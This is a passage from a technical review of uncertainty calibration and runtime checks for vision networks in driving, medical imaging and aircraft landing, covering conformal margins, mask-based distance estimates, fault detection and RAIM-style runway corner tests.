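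A more lenient loss counts the share of each signal's area left uncovered. With this loss, DiffusionDet needed a stretch of only 1.56, and the measured loss was 9 per cent against a target of 10. But the average loss is the same whether ten signals each lose a tenth of their area or one of the ten is missed entirely. If the objects were pedestrians, a planner's buffer might make the small losses harmless, but missing one person entirely could be fatal.

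Andéol and colleagues also tested a stricter rule that requires the boxes to cover 75 per cent of the signals in 90 per cent of images. Under this rule, DiffusionDet's stretch rose to 9.83. A single distant signal can determine whether an image passes, so a slightly stricter target can require a much larger margin. Andéol and colleagues think conformal prediction alone is unlikely to reach sufficiently low risk levels. At 10 boxes per image and 10 images a second, a 10 per cent error rate leaves ten objects uncovered every second.

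### Calibrating the threshold as well

The railway detectors discarded every box with a confidence below 0.3, and some missed signals may have had a box below that threshold. The method in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* calibrates this threshold too, then calibrates the margin and, separately, a list of possible classes for each object.

If engineers calibrate the threshold and then the margin on the same images, the threshold already depends on those images when they set the margin, so the images are no longer exchangeable with a new one. The method therefore calculates two thresholds. The software uses the first in operation, and it is calculated under the worst loss for the new image. The second is calculated under a loss of zero, keeps fewer boxes and is used only to calculate the margin. A margin large enough for this shorter list of boxes is also large enough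 for the longer list that the software keeps in operation.

Engineers have to fix the error budgets before they look at the calibration data. If they allow 5 per cent for location and 5 per cent for class, the guarantee limits the joint error to 10 per cent. The location budget must also exceed the threshold budget by at least 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration images. With 999 images and 2 per cent for the threshold, the location budget can't be below 2.1 per cent.

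One proposed loss for the threshold step is 1 if the detector outputs fewer boxes than there are labelled objects, and 0 otherwise. It ignores where the boxes are. If an image shows two pedestrians and the detector outputs one correct box and one box where there is no pedestrian, the loss is zero because the count is right. The margin step then has to expand a box until it reaches the missed pedestrian, which increases the margin for every object.

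The proof again requires that keeping more boxes never increase the loss. In practice it can, because a label may be matched to a newly kept box on the basis of class even though that box fits its position worse. The method therefore uses a slightly higher loss that never increases as boxes are added, which restores the guarantee but enlarges the margins. The method also requires at least one box in every image at the lowest threshold, or as many boxes as objects if no two labels may share a box.

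### Larger margins for harder objects

A fixed margin adds as much room around a clearly visible car as around one that is half hidden by a van. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) scaled the margin with the network's estimate of its uncertainty. They divided each calibration error by that estimate, took the ranked value of these ratios, and multiplied it by the estimate for each new box to get the margin. If the ranked value is 2.5, a side with an estimated uncertainty of 2 pixels gets a margin of 5 pixels, and one with 12 pixels gets 30.

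The average guarantee holds even if the network's uncertainty estimates are wrong, because the errors measured on the calibration data correct their overall scale. But if the network is wrong about an object and its estimated uncertainty is low, that object gets a small margin, and a guarantee that holds only on average does not protect it.

Ries and colleagues tested the method with the detector EfficientDet on three driving datasets, splitting the boxes into calibration and test sets 100 times. They allowed an error rate of 10 per cent for each of the four sides, so the guarantee for the whole box was only 60 per cent. The IoU compares the enlarged box with the label, so when the box covers the label, a higher IoU means less surplus area.

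| Dataset | Boxes | Coverage, fixed margin | Coverage, scaled margin | IoU, fixed margin | IoU, scaled margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 1,589 | 75% | 72% | 75.0% | 80.4% |
| BDD | 37,189 | 74% | 72% | 43.2% | 46.2% |
| CODA | 4,931 | 72% | 70% | 44.8% | 50.6% |

Scaling made the boxes tighter but reduced coverage by 2 to 3 percentage points. Coverage exceeded 60 per cent with both kinds of margin because the sides of a box often fail together. A car whose boxes leave more than a quarter of objects partly uncovered would still be unsafe without a large buffer, so these results are better suited to comparing methods than to choosing a margin.

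Engineers can also calibrate a separate margin for each class, but the true class is unknown on the road. Ries and colleagues therefore had the software compile a short list of likely classes, such as "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and use the largest of their margins. On KITTI, the lists contained 1.8 classes on average. With a permitted error of 5 per cent per side, fixed and scaled margins both covered 88 per cent of labels, but the IoU was 59 per cent with fixed margins and 70 per cent with scaled ones.

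### Confidence sets for masks

A segmentation network gives each pixel a score for every class and normally keeps only the class with the highest score. *Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation* (Mossina, Dalmau and Andéol, 2024) instead keeps every class whose score is at least 1 − λ, so a pixel can have several labels. A pixel at the edge of a pedestrian might be labelled both "person" and "road", and a cautious planner would treat it as a person. The method sets λ by conformal risk control, where the loss is the share of pixels whose true class is not among their labels.

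Mossina and colleagues calibrated the lists for street scenes (Cityscapes), general photographs (ADE20K) and aerial images (LoveDA), and averaged the results over ten random splits.

| Dataset | Classes | Permitted loss | Measured loss | Labels per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 19 | 5% | 4.1% | 1.00 |
| Cityscapes | 19 | 1% | 0.6% | 1.23 |
| Cityscapes | 19 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 2.00 |
| ADE20K | 150 | 10% | 9.8% | 1.36 |
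| ADE20K | 150 | 1% | 0.8% | 15.29 |
| LoveDA | 7 | 10% | 10.0% | 2.65 |
| LoveDA | 7 | 1% | 0.8% | 6.35 |

The measured loss stayed within the limit, but the lists of classes were not always useful. With a 1 per cent limit on the aerial images, the lists kept more than six of the seven classes per pixel on average. On Cityscapes, the ordinary mask met the 5 per cent limit without extra labels.

The loss per pixel can be small even when the model misses a whole person. One per cent of a 1,280 by 720 pixel image is about 9,200 pixels, enough to cover two pedestrians who each fill a box of 40 by 100 pixels. Mossina and colleagues suggest that future work calibrate only priority classes, such as pedestrians and cyclists. They also tried requiring every pixel's list to contain the true class, but then almost every list included almost every class.

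Davenport applies such a whole-mask guarantee to a single object, with more useful results. His method marks two regions for a polyp, a growth in the bowel that can become cancerous. The inner region should lie entirely within the polyp, and the outer region should contain all of it. This suits medical images, where marking too much or too little can harm the patient. A doctor can treat everything in the inner region as polyp and everything beyond the outer region as healthy tissue, and examine the band between them.

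With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90 per cent, the rank is 1,001 × 0.9, rounded up to 901.

- For the outer set, the software measures how far the true polyp extends beyond the predicted mask in each calibration image. It takes the 901st smallest distance and expands every new mask by that amount.
- For the inner set, it finds the highest score that the network gave to any healthy pixel in each image. It takes the 901st smallest of these scores and keeps only the pixels of a new image that score higher.

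Each set then has at least 90 per cent coverage. For both sets to be correct in 90 per cent of images, Davenport allows an error rate of 2 per cent for the inner set and 8 per cent for the outer one, because the network had more difficulty finding where a polyp ends.

He used 1,798 images from five public datasets and set aside 298 of them to choose between ways of scoring pixels. He then divided the other 1,500 into calibration and test images 1,000 times. Average coverage was at or above the chosen level. The choice of score strongly affected the size of the regions. The network's own scores gave close-fitting inner sets but very large outer ones, because the scores fell near the edge of a polyp and rose again farther away. Expanding by distance gave the tightest outer sets. Since every split mixed images from the same collection, the tests don't show whether the sets would hold for a new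 hospital with a different endoscope.

Other methods limit the average share of tumour pixels that the predicted mask misses. Davenport argues that covering the whole tumour with a stated probability is more informative, because it avoids errors at the edges. A treatment plan that misses 5 per cent of every tumour meets an average limit of 5 per cent but leaves diseased tissue in every patient.

### Rejecting uncertain pixels

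*Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* (2026) keeps one class per pixel and rejects pixels that are too uncertain. It sets a separate threshold for each predicted class, since the true class is unknown in operation. It chooses the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted pixels within the target on the calibration images.

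The tests used street scenes filmed from bicycles in Lisbon, with the classes path, obstacle and background. With a target error rate of 1 per cent, the DINOv2 network had a reported error rate of 0.5 per cent on accepted path pixels but 37 per cent on accepted obstacle pixels. SegFormer had a reported error rate of 0.6 per cent on accepted obstacle pixels but 98 per cent on accepted path pixels.

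The last figure conflicts with another result for the same network. Before any rejection, 93 per cent of SegFormer's path pixels were correct, and the method accepted 99 per cent of them. Unless the two results define their terms differently, at most about 7 per cent of the accepted pixels could be wrong. The size of the failure is therefore uncertain, but the results don't support the claim that the method controls risk for each class.

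The proof of conformal risk control doesn't apply to this rule either, because a stricter threshold can increase the error rate. If the software accepts 100 pixels, 5 of them wrong, and a stricter threshold removes 50 correct ones, the rate rises from 5 to 10 per cent. The labels are also a weakness, because two other networks and a colour filter produced them and people checked only some. A low error rate would therefore partly measure agreement between networks.

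### When the data change

The main objection to conformal margins is that road conditions will differ from those in the calibration set. In the earlier example, coverage was 95 per cent by day and 70 per cent at night. If the share of night driving rises from 20 to 60 per cent, overall coverage falls from 90 to 80 per cent, even though the detector and the margin are unchanged. A new kind of scene can be worse, because the margin may fail on every image of it. If snow on the lens, for example, affects 5 per cent of images and the margin fails on all of them, coverage can fall from 90 to 85.5 per cent.

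Without labels, a vehicle can't check whether its boxes still have the same errors as the calibration boxes. Engineers have several remedies, and each needs some information about the new conditions.

Recalibration is the most direct way to handle a change in operating conditions, because only the calibration images, not the detector's training images, need to resemble those in operation for the guarantee to hold. Ries and colleagues trained a detector on BDD and tested it on CODA, which has different scenes. They describe this as a test under distribution shift, but their procedure suggests that they also took the calibration boxes from CODA. Coverage with fixed margins was 72 per cent, well above the guaranteed 60. This supports recalibrating with labels from the new conditions, but it doesn't show what happens if nobody notices the change. Enlarging the boxes also corrected fewer badly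 placed detections on CODA than on the other two datasets, so recalibration doesn't make up for a weaker detector.

If only the mix of conditions changes and engineers know the new mix, they can reweight the old calibration errors. Suppose the calibration set contains 80 daytime boxes and 20 night-time boxes, and the car will now drive at night 60 per cent of the time. Each night-time error gets a weight of 3 and each daytime error a weight of 0.5. Engineers sort the errors from smallest to largest, placing the new box last as if its error were infinitely large, and add up the weights in that order. The margin is the error at which the sum reaches 90 per cent of the total weight, including the new box's. The 100 weighted calibration boxes carry about as much information as 50 equally weighted ones. Reweighting can't correct for snow if no calibration image contains any.

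Another approach makes the margin large enough to cover any change up to a set size. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), which applies conformal boxes to runways, mentions such variants for deliberate image manipulation and distribution shift. Engineers then have to justify the size limit, much as they have to justify the minimum IoU for the enlargement theorem.

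The Lisbon study also tested its method on COCO, a collection of general photographs. Uncertainty separated correct from incorrect pixels less well there, and the study recommends continuous monitoring and regular recalibration. Some adaptive methods recalibrate automatically, widening the margin after each miss and narrowing it slightly after each success. They require prompt feedback on whether the margin was sufficient. A train could sometimes get this feedback by comparing its earlier boxes with a signal's surveyed position after passing it, but there is no such record for a pedestrian who has walked away.

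## Recomputing geometry from segmentation masks

Calibration adds a margin to the network's estimate, whereas recomputing replaces the estimate with a value calculated from a segmentation mask. Because a mask follows an object's outline, it can locate the object's edges more precisely than a detector's box. But any error in the mask carries over to every value calculated from it.

### From pixels to measurements

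Many measurements require only the mask's outermost pixels.

- The leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest pixels give the sides of a bounding box.
- The lowest pixel also gives the contact point, where a pedestrian or car touches the ground.
- The largest distance between two pixels, multiplied by the size of a pixel, gives a diameter. A tumour 25 pixels across in a scan with 0.8 mm pixels has a diameter of 20 mm.
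- The contact point's height in the image gives the distance, if the software knows how the camera is mounted.

A few wrong pixels can therefore cause a large error. One stray pixel 40 pixels to the left of a pedestrian widens the box by 40 pixels. Software can remove stray pixels by keeping only the largest connected region, but if a lamp post splits the pedestrian's mask in two, this deletes the smaller part.

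Measurements calculated from the same mask agree with one another even when the mask is wrong. If the mask leaves out a pedestrian's shoes, the box calculated from it ends above the shoes and the estimated distance is too large. If the detector's own box includes the shoes, the difference between the two boxes is evidence of the error. The software should therefore compare them before replacing the detector's box with the one calculated from the mask.

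### Distance from the ground contact point

The formula for distance, as van Dijk and de Croon give it, is

Z = fY/y,

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, Y its height above the ground, and y the number of pixels between the horizon and the contact point. The line of sight from the camera to the contact point drops Y metres over a distance of Z metres. In the image, it drops y pixels over f pixels. The two triangles have the same shape, so Y/Z = y/f.

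With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a camera height of 1.5 m and a contact point 50 pixels below the horizon, the distance is 1,500/50 = 30 m. If the mask misses the lowest 5 pixels of the pedestrian, the formula gives 1,500/45 = 33.3 m. By the braking formula that Kaul and colleagues use, a car at 15 m/s with a reaction time of 0.3 s would then brake at 3.9 m/s² instead of the 4.4 m/s² needed to stop in time. It would hit the pedestrian at 18 km/h unless a later image corrected the distance.

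A half-degree error in the camera's pitch shifts the contact point by 8.7 pixels relative to the assumed horizon. The formula then gives 36.3 m if the camera points lower than the software assumes and 25.5 m if it points higher.

| Error | True distance 15 m | 30 m | 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask misses the lowest 5 pixels | 15.8 m | 33.3 m | 75 m |
| Mask misses the lowest 15 cm | 16.7 m | 33.3 m | 66.7 m |
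| Camera points 0.5° too low | 16.4 m | 36.3 m | 92.2 m |
| Camera points 0.5° too high | 13.8 m | 25.5 m | 44.5 m |
| Road rises by 1 per cent from the car onwards | 16.7 m | 37.5 m | 100 m |

An error of one pixel in the image changes the estimated distance by about Z²/(fY) metres, where Z is the distance, f is the focal length in pixels and Y is the camera height. This is 0.6 m at a distance of 30 m and 2.4 m at 60 m. *Analytical Modeling and Correction of Distance Error in Homography-Based Ground-Plane Mapping* (2026) derives the same roughly quadratic growth in distance error for small errors in the image-to-ground mapping.

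The distance error caused by a fixed pixel error therefore shrinks quickly as the car approaches. But if dark shoes blend into the asphalt, the mask may miss the lowest 15 cm of the pedestrian at every distance. The line of sight through the lowest visible point then meets the ground 1.5/1.35 = 1.11 times as far away as the pedestrian, so the estimated distance is 11 per cent too large in every image. Extending the mask downwards by a calibrated margin, as in Davenport's outer sets, would reduce this error or cause the distance to be underestimated, which is safer.

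### What the formula assumes

The formula depends on four assumptions, besides a known focal length and camera height.

- The ground is flat. A road that rises ahead makes obstacles seem farther away, and one that falls makes them seem closer.
- The software knows the camera's pitch.
- The contact point is visible. If a parked car hides the lowest 60 cm of a pedestrian 30 m away, the formula gives 50 m.
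- The mask ends where the object touches the ground.

*CHARM3R* (2025), which presents a detector meant to handle changes in camera height, extends the formula to tilted cameras and to roads made of flat pieces with different slopes. It reports no experiments on sloping roads, with the justification that flat ground is a reasonable assumption within some distance. For drones, *DAPM* (2026) calculates the distance to ideal flat ground and uses it only as an input to a depth network. Uneven terrain and errors in the camera's position make this distance unsuitable as a rigid limit, and therefore as a range for clipping.

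A vehicle can check some of these assumptions while driving. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation Framework for Vehicle Safety Systems* (2026) estimates pitch from lane markings and falls back on a network that finds the horizon. According to the paper, a pitch of 2° can cause errors of more than 10 per cent at typical following distances. With the contact-point formula, an uncorrected pitch of 2° can produce an estimate of 99 m when the true distance is 30 m.

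Software can also check the pixels just below the mask. If they belong to a parked car instead of the road, the contact point is probably hidden. The software can then use the distance to the parked car as a cautious substitute for the distance to the pedestrian, who is behind it. But this check relies on the network to label the parked car correctly, and the vehicle has no comparable check that the mask itself is correct.

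### Moving keypoints to the edge of a tooth

A mask can also correct points that another network has placed. Dentists measure bone loss on an X-ray from three points on the side of a tooth: the lower end of the enamel, the current edge of the bone and the tip of the root. *Periodontal Bone Loss Analysis via Keypoint Detection With Heuristic Post-Processing* (Banks, Thengane and colleagues, 2025) trained a version of YOLOv8 to find these and other keypoints on 193 X-rays showing 582 teeth. These three points must lie on the edge of the tooth, but the network often placed them inside it or well outside it.

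The post-processor corrects them in three steps.

1. A separate network draws a mask for each tooth.
2. For each set of keypoints, the software selects the mask whose edge is closest on average.
3. It moves each keypoint to the nearest pixel on that edge.

Banks and colleagues counted a keypoint as correct if its distance from the label was below a set percentage of the average diagonal of the tooth boxes. If that diagonal is 24 mm, a tolerance of 5 per cent is 1.2 mm.

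| Tolerance | All keypoints, before | After | End of enamel, rear side of tooth, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36.0% | 40.1% | 33.7% | 40.5% |
| 25% | 75.2% | 72.6% | 74.7% | 67.5% |
| 50% | 90.1% | 89.3% | 98.1% | 94.9% |

More keypoints were almost exactly right after the correction, but more were also badly wrong, and the mean error rose slightly. The overall averages changed little compared with their variation of about 5 percentage points between the five cross-validation rounds. The correction fails when the mask is poor or a keypoint starts too far from its proper place. Banks and colleagues did not apply it to points between the roots, because overlapping roots make the edges there impossible to separate.

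The diagnosis hardly improved. The Dice score for classifying bone loss rose from 0.577 to 0.593 on the front side of the teeth, but performance fell slightly on the rear side. Neither version correctly identified any of the few severe cases. One likely reason the diagnosis changed so little is that many keypoints were at the right height but too far to one side. Bone loss is measured along the tooth, so moving such a point sideways onto the edge barely changes the result.

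The software can measure how far it moves each keypoint, so it could skip long moves and flag those points for a dentist to check. This would catch many of the failures without needing labels, though it would miss those where a keypoint moves a short distance to the wrong edge.

### Boxes and masks compared for distance

Mask-based distances can be more accurate overall and still have larger hazardous errors. *Deep in the Jungle* (Raynes, Brookes and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for this, although its purpose was to count chimpanzees. The study used two depth networks, DPT and Depth Anything, to measure the distance between chimpanzees and fixed cameras in Taï National Park, Côte d'Ivoire, and compared the results with experts' estimates in 1,659 images, each showing one animal.

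For each animal, a detector drew a box, and a segmentation network turned the box into a mask. The box distance was the 20th percentile of the depths inside the box, so a fifth of its pixels were closer. The mask distance was the depth at the mask's centre. Because the two methods use different regions and different rules for choosing a depth, the mask alone may not account for the differences between the distances.

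| Depth network and region | Mean absolute error | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|
| DPT, box | 1.81 m | +0.59 m |
| DPT, mask | 1.70 m | +0.84 m |
| Depth Anything, box | 2.03 m | +1.49 m |
| Depth Anything, mask | 3.00 m | +2.80 m |

With DPT, the mask had a smaller absolute error than the box but overstated the distance more on average. Let O be the average overstatement and U the average understatement, each counted as zero in images where the error goes the other way. The absolute error is then O + U and the signed error is O − U, so the two columns give O = 1.20 m and U = 0.61 m for the box, and O = 1.27 m and U = 0.43 m for the mask.

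The mask therefore reduced understatement by 18 cm and increased overstatement by 7 cm. For obstacles in front of a vehicle, the box would be better if a metre of overstatement counted more than about 2.6 times as much as a metre of understatement.

In one image, a chimpanzee partly hidden by leaves was 6.5 m from the camera. The box gave a distance of 4.40 m because it included the leaves in front of the animal, while the mask excluded most of them and gave 6.96 m. The mask's estimate was much closer but 46 cm too long, while the box's was 2.1 m too short, which is the more cautious error. A robot that also had to avoid the leaves would need the shorter distance.

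However, boxes are not always more cautious. At a distance of 0.5 m, the mean error with DPT was 5.74 m for boxes and 1.98 m for masks. An estimate can fall short of the true distance by at most 0.5 m here, so errors this large must be overestimates. Raynes and colleagues attribute the lower error with masks to better calibration and to masks excluding more of the background.

The direction of the error also mattered for counting chimpanzees, because overestimating their distance lowers the estimated population density. The estimated population was 2,454 with manual distances, 1,917 with DPT and boxes, and 1,651 with DPT and masks. Masks gave more accurate distances than boxes but a less accurate count, although the uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

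### Detecting corrupted masks

Software can test whether a mask looks like a normal output before measuring anything from it. *APSS Metrics for Fault Detection* (Turco, Fezza and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of this kind for hardware faults, such as a flipped bit in one of the network's stored weights. The test calculates four properties of each mask.

- Area is the number of pixels in each class.
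- Position is a sum over the pixels of a class, weighted by their place in the image.
- Symmetry measures how well one half of a class's region matches the mirrored other half.
- Shape is the approximate number of right angles in the outlines.

Turco and colleagues recorded the lowest and highest value of each property on fault-free masks from Cityscapes training images. During operation, the software raises an alarm if any property falls outside its range. The check needs no labels or access to the network's internals.

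To test the method, they changed single bits in the segmentation network Fast-SCNN and collected 68,001 faulty masks. They judged 88 per cent of these critical, for example because a large region or a person was misclassified.

| Property | Critical masks detected | False alarms on tolerable masks |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 96.37% | 0.26% |
| Position | 95.76% | 0.21% |
| Symmetry | 97.74% | 1.17% |
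| Shape | 56.76% | 0.20% |
| Any of the four | 99.05% | 1.83% |

In 43 per cent of the critical masks, every pixel had the same class, usually "road". A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, and no class covered more than 1.6 million in the fault-free masks, so the area limit catches all single-class masks. Among the other critical masks, the combined test missed about 1.9 per cent, twice the overall rate.

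The limits are also too wide to reveal a missing pedestrian. Many street scenes contain no people, so the minimum area for "person" is zero, and the maximum is 740,000 pixels, about a third of the image. If a fault relabels a 4,000-pixel pedestrian as road, the areas of both classes can easily stay within their ranges. Ordinary network errors, which the test was not designed to detect, can also stay within the limits. For example, a mask that misses a pedestrian's shoes looks normal by all four measures.

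The measured false alarm rate of 1.83 per cent would be a problem if it also held during normal driving, because a system processing ten images a second would raise a false alarm every five or six seconds. Since the faults in the study are permanent, software could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting. The limits also depend on the dataset, as Turco and colleagues acknowledge, so engineers would have to set them again for a different city or camera.

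### Restoring plausible anatomy

In medicine, some post-processors repair implausible masks instead of rejecting them. *Cardiac Segmentation with Strong Anatomical Guarantees* (Painchaud, Skandarani and colleagues, 2020) defines 16 rules for heart masks in MRI scans and 12 for ultrasound. For example, an MRI mask must not contain two left ventricles or a hole in the heart muscle, and the left ventricle must not touch the right one.

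The repair uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a mask into a short code and rebuilds a mask from that code. The code here has 32 numbers.

1. Before use, the software generates 4 million codes whose rebuilt masks obey all the rules.
2. If a new mask breaks a rule, the software compresses it and finds the nearest of these valid codes.
3. It moves the new mask's code towards the valid one and rebuilds the mask at several points along the way.
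4. It keeps the valid mask that required the smallest move.

Painchaud and colleagues applied this to the results of 11 segmentation methods on about 1,080 MRI images. Each method had produced between 55 and 572 invalid masks, and none remained afterwards. The most accurate method's Dice score fell only from 0.926 to 0.923. In ultrasound, no invalid masks remained for six of seven methods, but two remained for the seventh, although the post-processing was meant to guarantee none. An earlier version of the work, *Cardiac MRI Segmentation with Strong Anatomical Guarantees* (2019), announced that the post-processing method would become part of QIR, a commercial program for heart images.

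Unlike a minimum IoU, the rules can be checked while the system is running, because they concern only the mask. But a valid mask can still be inaccurate. Doctors use heart masks to calculate the ejection fraction, the share of the left ventricle's blood that each heartbeat pumps out. For the least accurate MRI method, the repair made all 572 invalid masks valid but increased the average error in the ejection fraction from 6.2 to 9.1 percentage points. Painchaud and colleagues note that the repair requires the original mask to show the heart in roughly the right position and orientation, because it uses that mask to align the image.

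Even small errors in valid masks can change a diagnosis. Suppose a ventricle holds 120 ml when full and 72 ml after contracting, which gives an ejection fraction of 40 per cent. If the mask of the contracted ventricle is too small and gives 54 ml, the computed ejection fraction is 55 per cent. Both masks can satisfy every rule, so the repair would leave them unchanged.

A correct mask can also break a rule if the patient's anatomy is unusual. Some people are born with a hole in the wall between the ventricles, so a correct mask may show the two ventricles touching. The repair would then add a wall where there is none. Painchaud and colleagues set their thresholds so that all clinically relevant training masks passed, including those of sick patients, but this doesn't cover conditions absent from the training data.

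*Post-DAE* (Larrazabal, Martínez and colleagues, 2020) trained an autoencoder to restore deliberately damaged lung masks and tested it on chest X-rays. The autoencoder rebuilds every mask, not only implausible ones, and it helped poor masks most. For the weakest version of one segmentation method, the Dice score rose from 0.858 to 0.922. For the strongest version, it fell from 0.956 to 0.951, although the largest boundary errors still shrank.

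Larrazabal and colleagues then used 38 X-rays of tuberculosis patients, each with two masks drawn by experts. One mask covered only the air-filled part of the lungs, and the other covered the whole lungs as expected, including areas hidden by fluid. When they ran the air-filled masks through the autoencoder, the results moved closer to the expected outline. They call this both an advantage and a limitation. The change helps a doctor who wants the outline of the whole lung, but it removes evidence of disease when a doctor wants to know how much of the lung contains air.

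A post-processor that receives only the mask cannot avoid this limitation. If part of a lung is missing from the mask, the segmentation network may have overlooked it or fluid may have filled it. When both causes produce the same mask, the post-processor has to return the same result. To tell them apart, the software would have to analyze the image again or show a doctor both the original and repaired masks.

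### When box and mask errors are independent

Comparing a box with a mask is useful only if they don't usually fail together. When one network produces both, both output branches use the same internal features. If those features don't separate a dark coat from a dark wall, both branches are likely to leave out the coat. Their training labels may also share errors, for example if engineers calculated the box labels from the mask labels.

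Suppose the lower edges of the box and the mask each have a typical error of 4 pixels (one standard deviation). If the errors are independent, the two edges typically differ by 5.7 pixels, and averaging them reduces the typical error to 2.8 pixels. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the edges typically differ by only 1.8 pixels, but their average has a typical error of 3.9 pixels. Close agreement can therefore result from strongly correlated errors rather than small ones. Engineers can measure the correlation on labelled images, but in operation the software can measure only the difference between the edges.

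In the chimpanzee study, the box and mask methods shared some errors. The masks came from the detector's boxes, so the roughly 37 per cent of animals that the detector missed had no mask either. In one hazy image, an animal was 4.5 m away, but the box gave 2.64 m and the mask 2.56 m because the mask had not separated the animal from the leaves. In another image, an animal was 0.5 m away, but the two methods gave 4.11 and 4.17 m because both used the same wrong depth map.

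Separate networks can also share errors if they rely on the same part of the image. Van Dijk and de Croon found that MonoDepth needs a strong edge where an object meets the ground. When they removed the lower edge of a car, the depth map showed its sides as two thin, separate objects. When they added shadows under a fridge and a dog that MonoDepth had missed, it detected both. A dark car on wet asphalt might therefore lose its lower edge in both the mask and the depth map.

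Comparing distances from two formulas that use the same mask can reveal a pitch error but may miss a mask error. A pedestrian 1.70 m tall and 30 m away is 57 pixels tall in the example camera's image. If the mask misses the lowest 5 pixels, the contact point gives 33.3 m and the pedestrian's height in the image gives 32.9 m, so the two distances nearly agree but are both about 3 m too large. If the mask is correct but the pitch is wrong by half a degree, the contact point gives 36.3 m while the height still gives 30 m.

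A licence plate provides a more independent check for cars, because its size is known and locating it doesn't depend on finding where the tyres meet the road. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026) calculates that with a camera pitch of 3°, misjudging the pitch by 1° changes the distance estimated from the plate by only 0.09 per cent. That is 3 cm at 30 m, where the same error would change the distance estimated from the contact point by up to 16 m. However, the plate and the contact point are in the same image, so glare or a dirty lens can obscure both.

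## Checking estimated positions against known geometry

The size of a licence plate provides an independent check on the distance to a car. Software can check a landing aircraft's whole position in a similar way, because the coordinates of the runway's corners are known. It can test whether the corners a network marked in the image could belong to that runway, and reject the position estimate if they could not. The test needs no labels, so it can run during every approach.

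### From four corners to a position

The network marks the four corners of the runway in the camera image. A solver then searches for the camera position and orientation from which the real corners would appear as close as possible to the marks. The reprojection error is the distance in the image between a mark and where its corner would appear from that position and orientation.

*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a runway 3 km long and 50 m wide. The camera is 1 km before the near end, 150 m up and in line with the runway's centre. In its image, the near end is 368 pixels wide and the far end 92 pixels. If the solver's best position puts a far corner 2 pixels left of where the network marked it, the reprojection error at that corner is 2 pixels.

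The solver must find six unknowns, three coordinates and three angles. Each corner supplies two measurements, its horizontal and vertical position in the image. Three corners give six measurements for six unknowns, so the solver can usually match the estimated corner positions exactly, even if one is wrong. A fourth corner adds two measurements that may contradict the others.

These two spare measurements can be used to check the four marks against the runway's known shape. Any four marks that form a convex quadrilateral are an exact view of some parallelogram. They fit the simulated runway only if that parallelogram has right angles and is 60 times as long as it is wide.

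Santa Cruz and Shoukry's certified landing filter also relies on the runway's known shape, but it replaces a suspect estimate instead of rejecting it.

### A check adapted from satellite navigation

A GPS receiver needs signals from four satellites to calculate its three coordinates and the error of its clock. With a fifth, it can test whether the signals agree. In aviation, this test is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts RAIM to runway corners, using a network that outputs each corner's position and the standard deviations of its horizontal and vertical errors.

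1. The solver finds the camera position and orientation that best fit the marks, giving less weight to marks with a large predicted standard deviation.
2. The software calculates where the corners would appear from there and subtracts the marks, which gives eight differences, or residuals.
3. It divides each residual r by the predicted standard deviation σ, squares the results and adds them up: S = Σ (r/σ)².
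4. It rejects the estimate if S is above a fixed limit.

If the errors of the marks are independent and follow bell curves with the predicted standard deviations, S follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom. Its average is then 2, and the probability that it exceeds a limit t is

e^(−t/2).

A limit of 13.8 therefore rejects one good estimate in 1,000, and a limit of 23.0 rejects one in 100,000.

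The published pseudocode reverses the condition in its last step. It rejects an estimate when the probability density of S is high, which, with two degrees of freedom, happens when the marks fit well. The accompanying text gives the correct rule.

Valentin and colleagues trained their network on 10,093 images and validated it on 1,261 from LARD, a dataset of runway images with labelled corners. They cropped each image to 224 by 224 pixels around the runway, so the tests don't cover finding the runway in the full image. Three versions of the network had mean errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, measured in the cropped image. If the runway was too large to fit, they shrank the image before cropping, so one pixel in the crop can correspond to several in the original.

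The predicted standard deviations were typically about 1 pixel and slightly too small. Valentin and colleagues estimate that raising them by about 20 per cent would correct this on the validation images. Without the correction, S is up to 1.44 times too large. A limit designed for one false alarm in 100,000 images would then produce one in about 3,000. At 30 images a second, false alarms would occur about every minute and a half instead of about once an hour.

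On the unaltered validation images, the distribution of S closely matched the theory. Valentin and colleagues then recalculated S as if the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close, a mistake it had made in one example. The values for the faulty and unaltered cases were clearly separated in a plot, but the researchers tested only this fault and gave no detection or false-alarm rates.

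The same fault can be much harder to detect from another viewpoint. In the simulated view, placing the far end 184 m too close moves its corners down by 13 pixels and outwards by 2. The solver can compensate for the downward shift by changing the estimated height and pitch, which leaves about 2 pixels of error at each far corner. If the standard deviation is 1 pixel, this remaining error adds about 10 to S. A check with a limit of 13.8 would then catch the fault in only about a third of images.

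### How wrong an accepted position can be

Even a single misplaced corner can pass the check. Suppose the network marks one near corner of the simulated runway 20 pixels (2.7 m on the ground) too far in, perhaps because it mistook a painted line for the runway edge. The near end then appears 348 pixels wide instead of 368, so the solver places the aircraft 56 m too far from the runway and 11 m too high. From that position, the far end should be 90.6 pixels wide, and its marked width is 91.9 pixels. This 1.3-pixel difference adds only 0.8 to S.

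Passing the check therefore doesn't show that the position is accurate. RAIM adds a protection level, a limit on the position error that also allows for undetected faults. The probability that the error exceeds this level without an alarm must stay below a stated risk. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues calculate a protection level for each coordinate and angle:

PL = g·λ + k·σ.

The first term covers an undetected fault. The fault leaves a trace in the residuals, and λ is the largest trace, in standard deviations, that the check may miss with the permitted probability. The factor g is the position error per unit of trace, for the worst corner and error direction. The second term covers ordinary noise. In this term, σ is the standard deviation of the estimated coordinate, and k is the number of standard deviations needed to meet the permitted risk.

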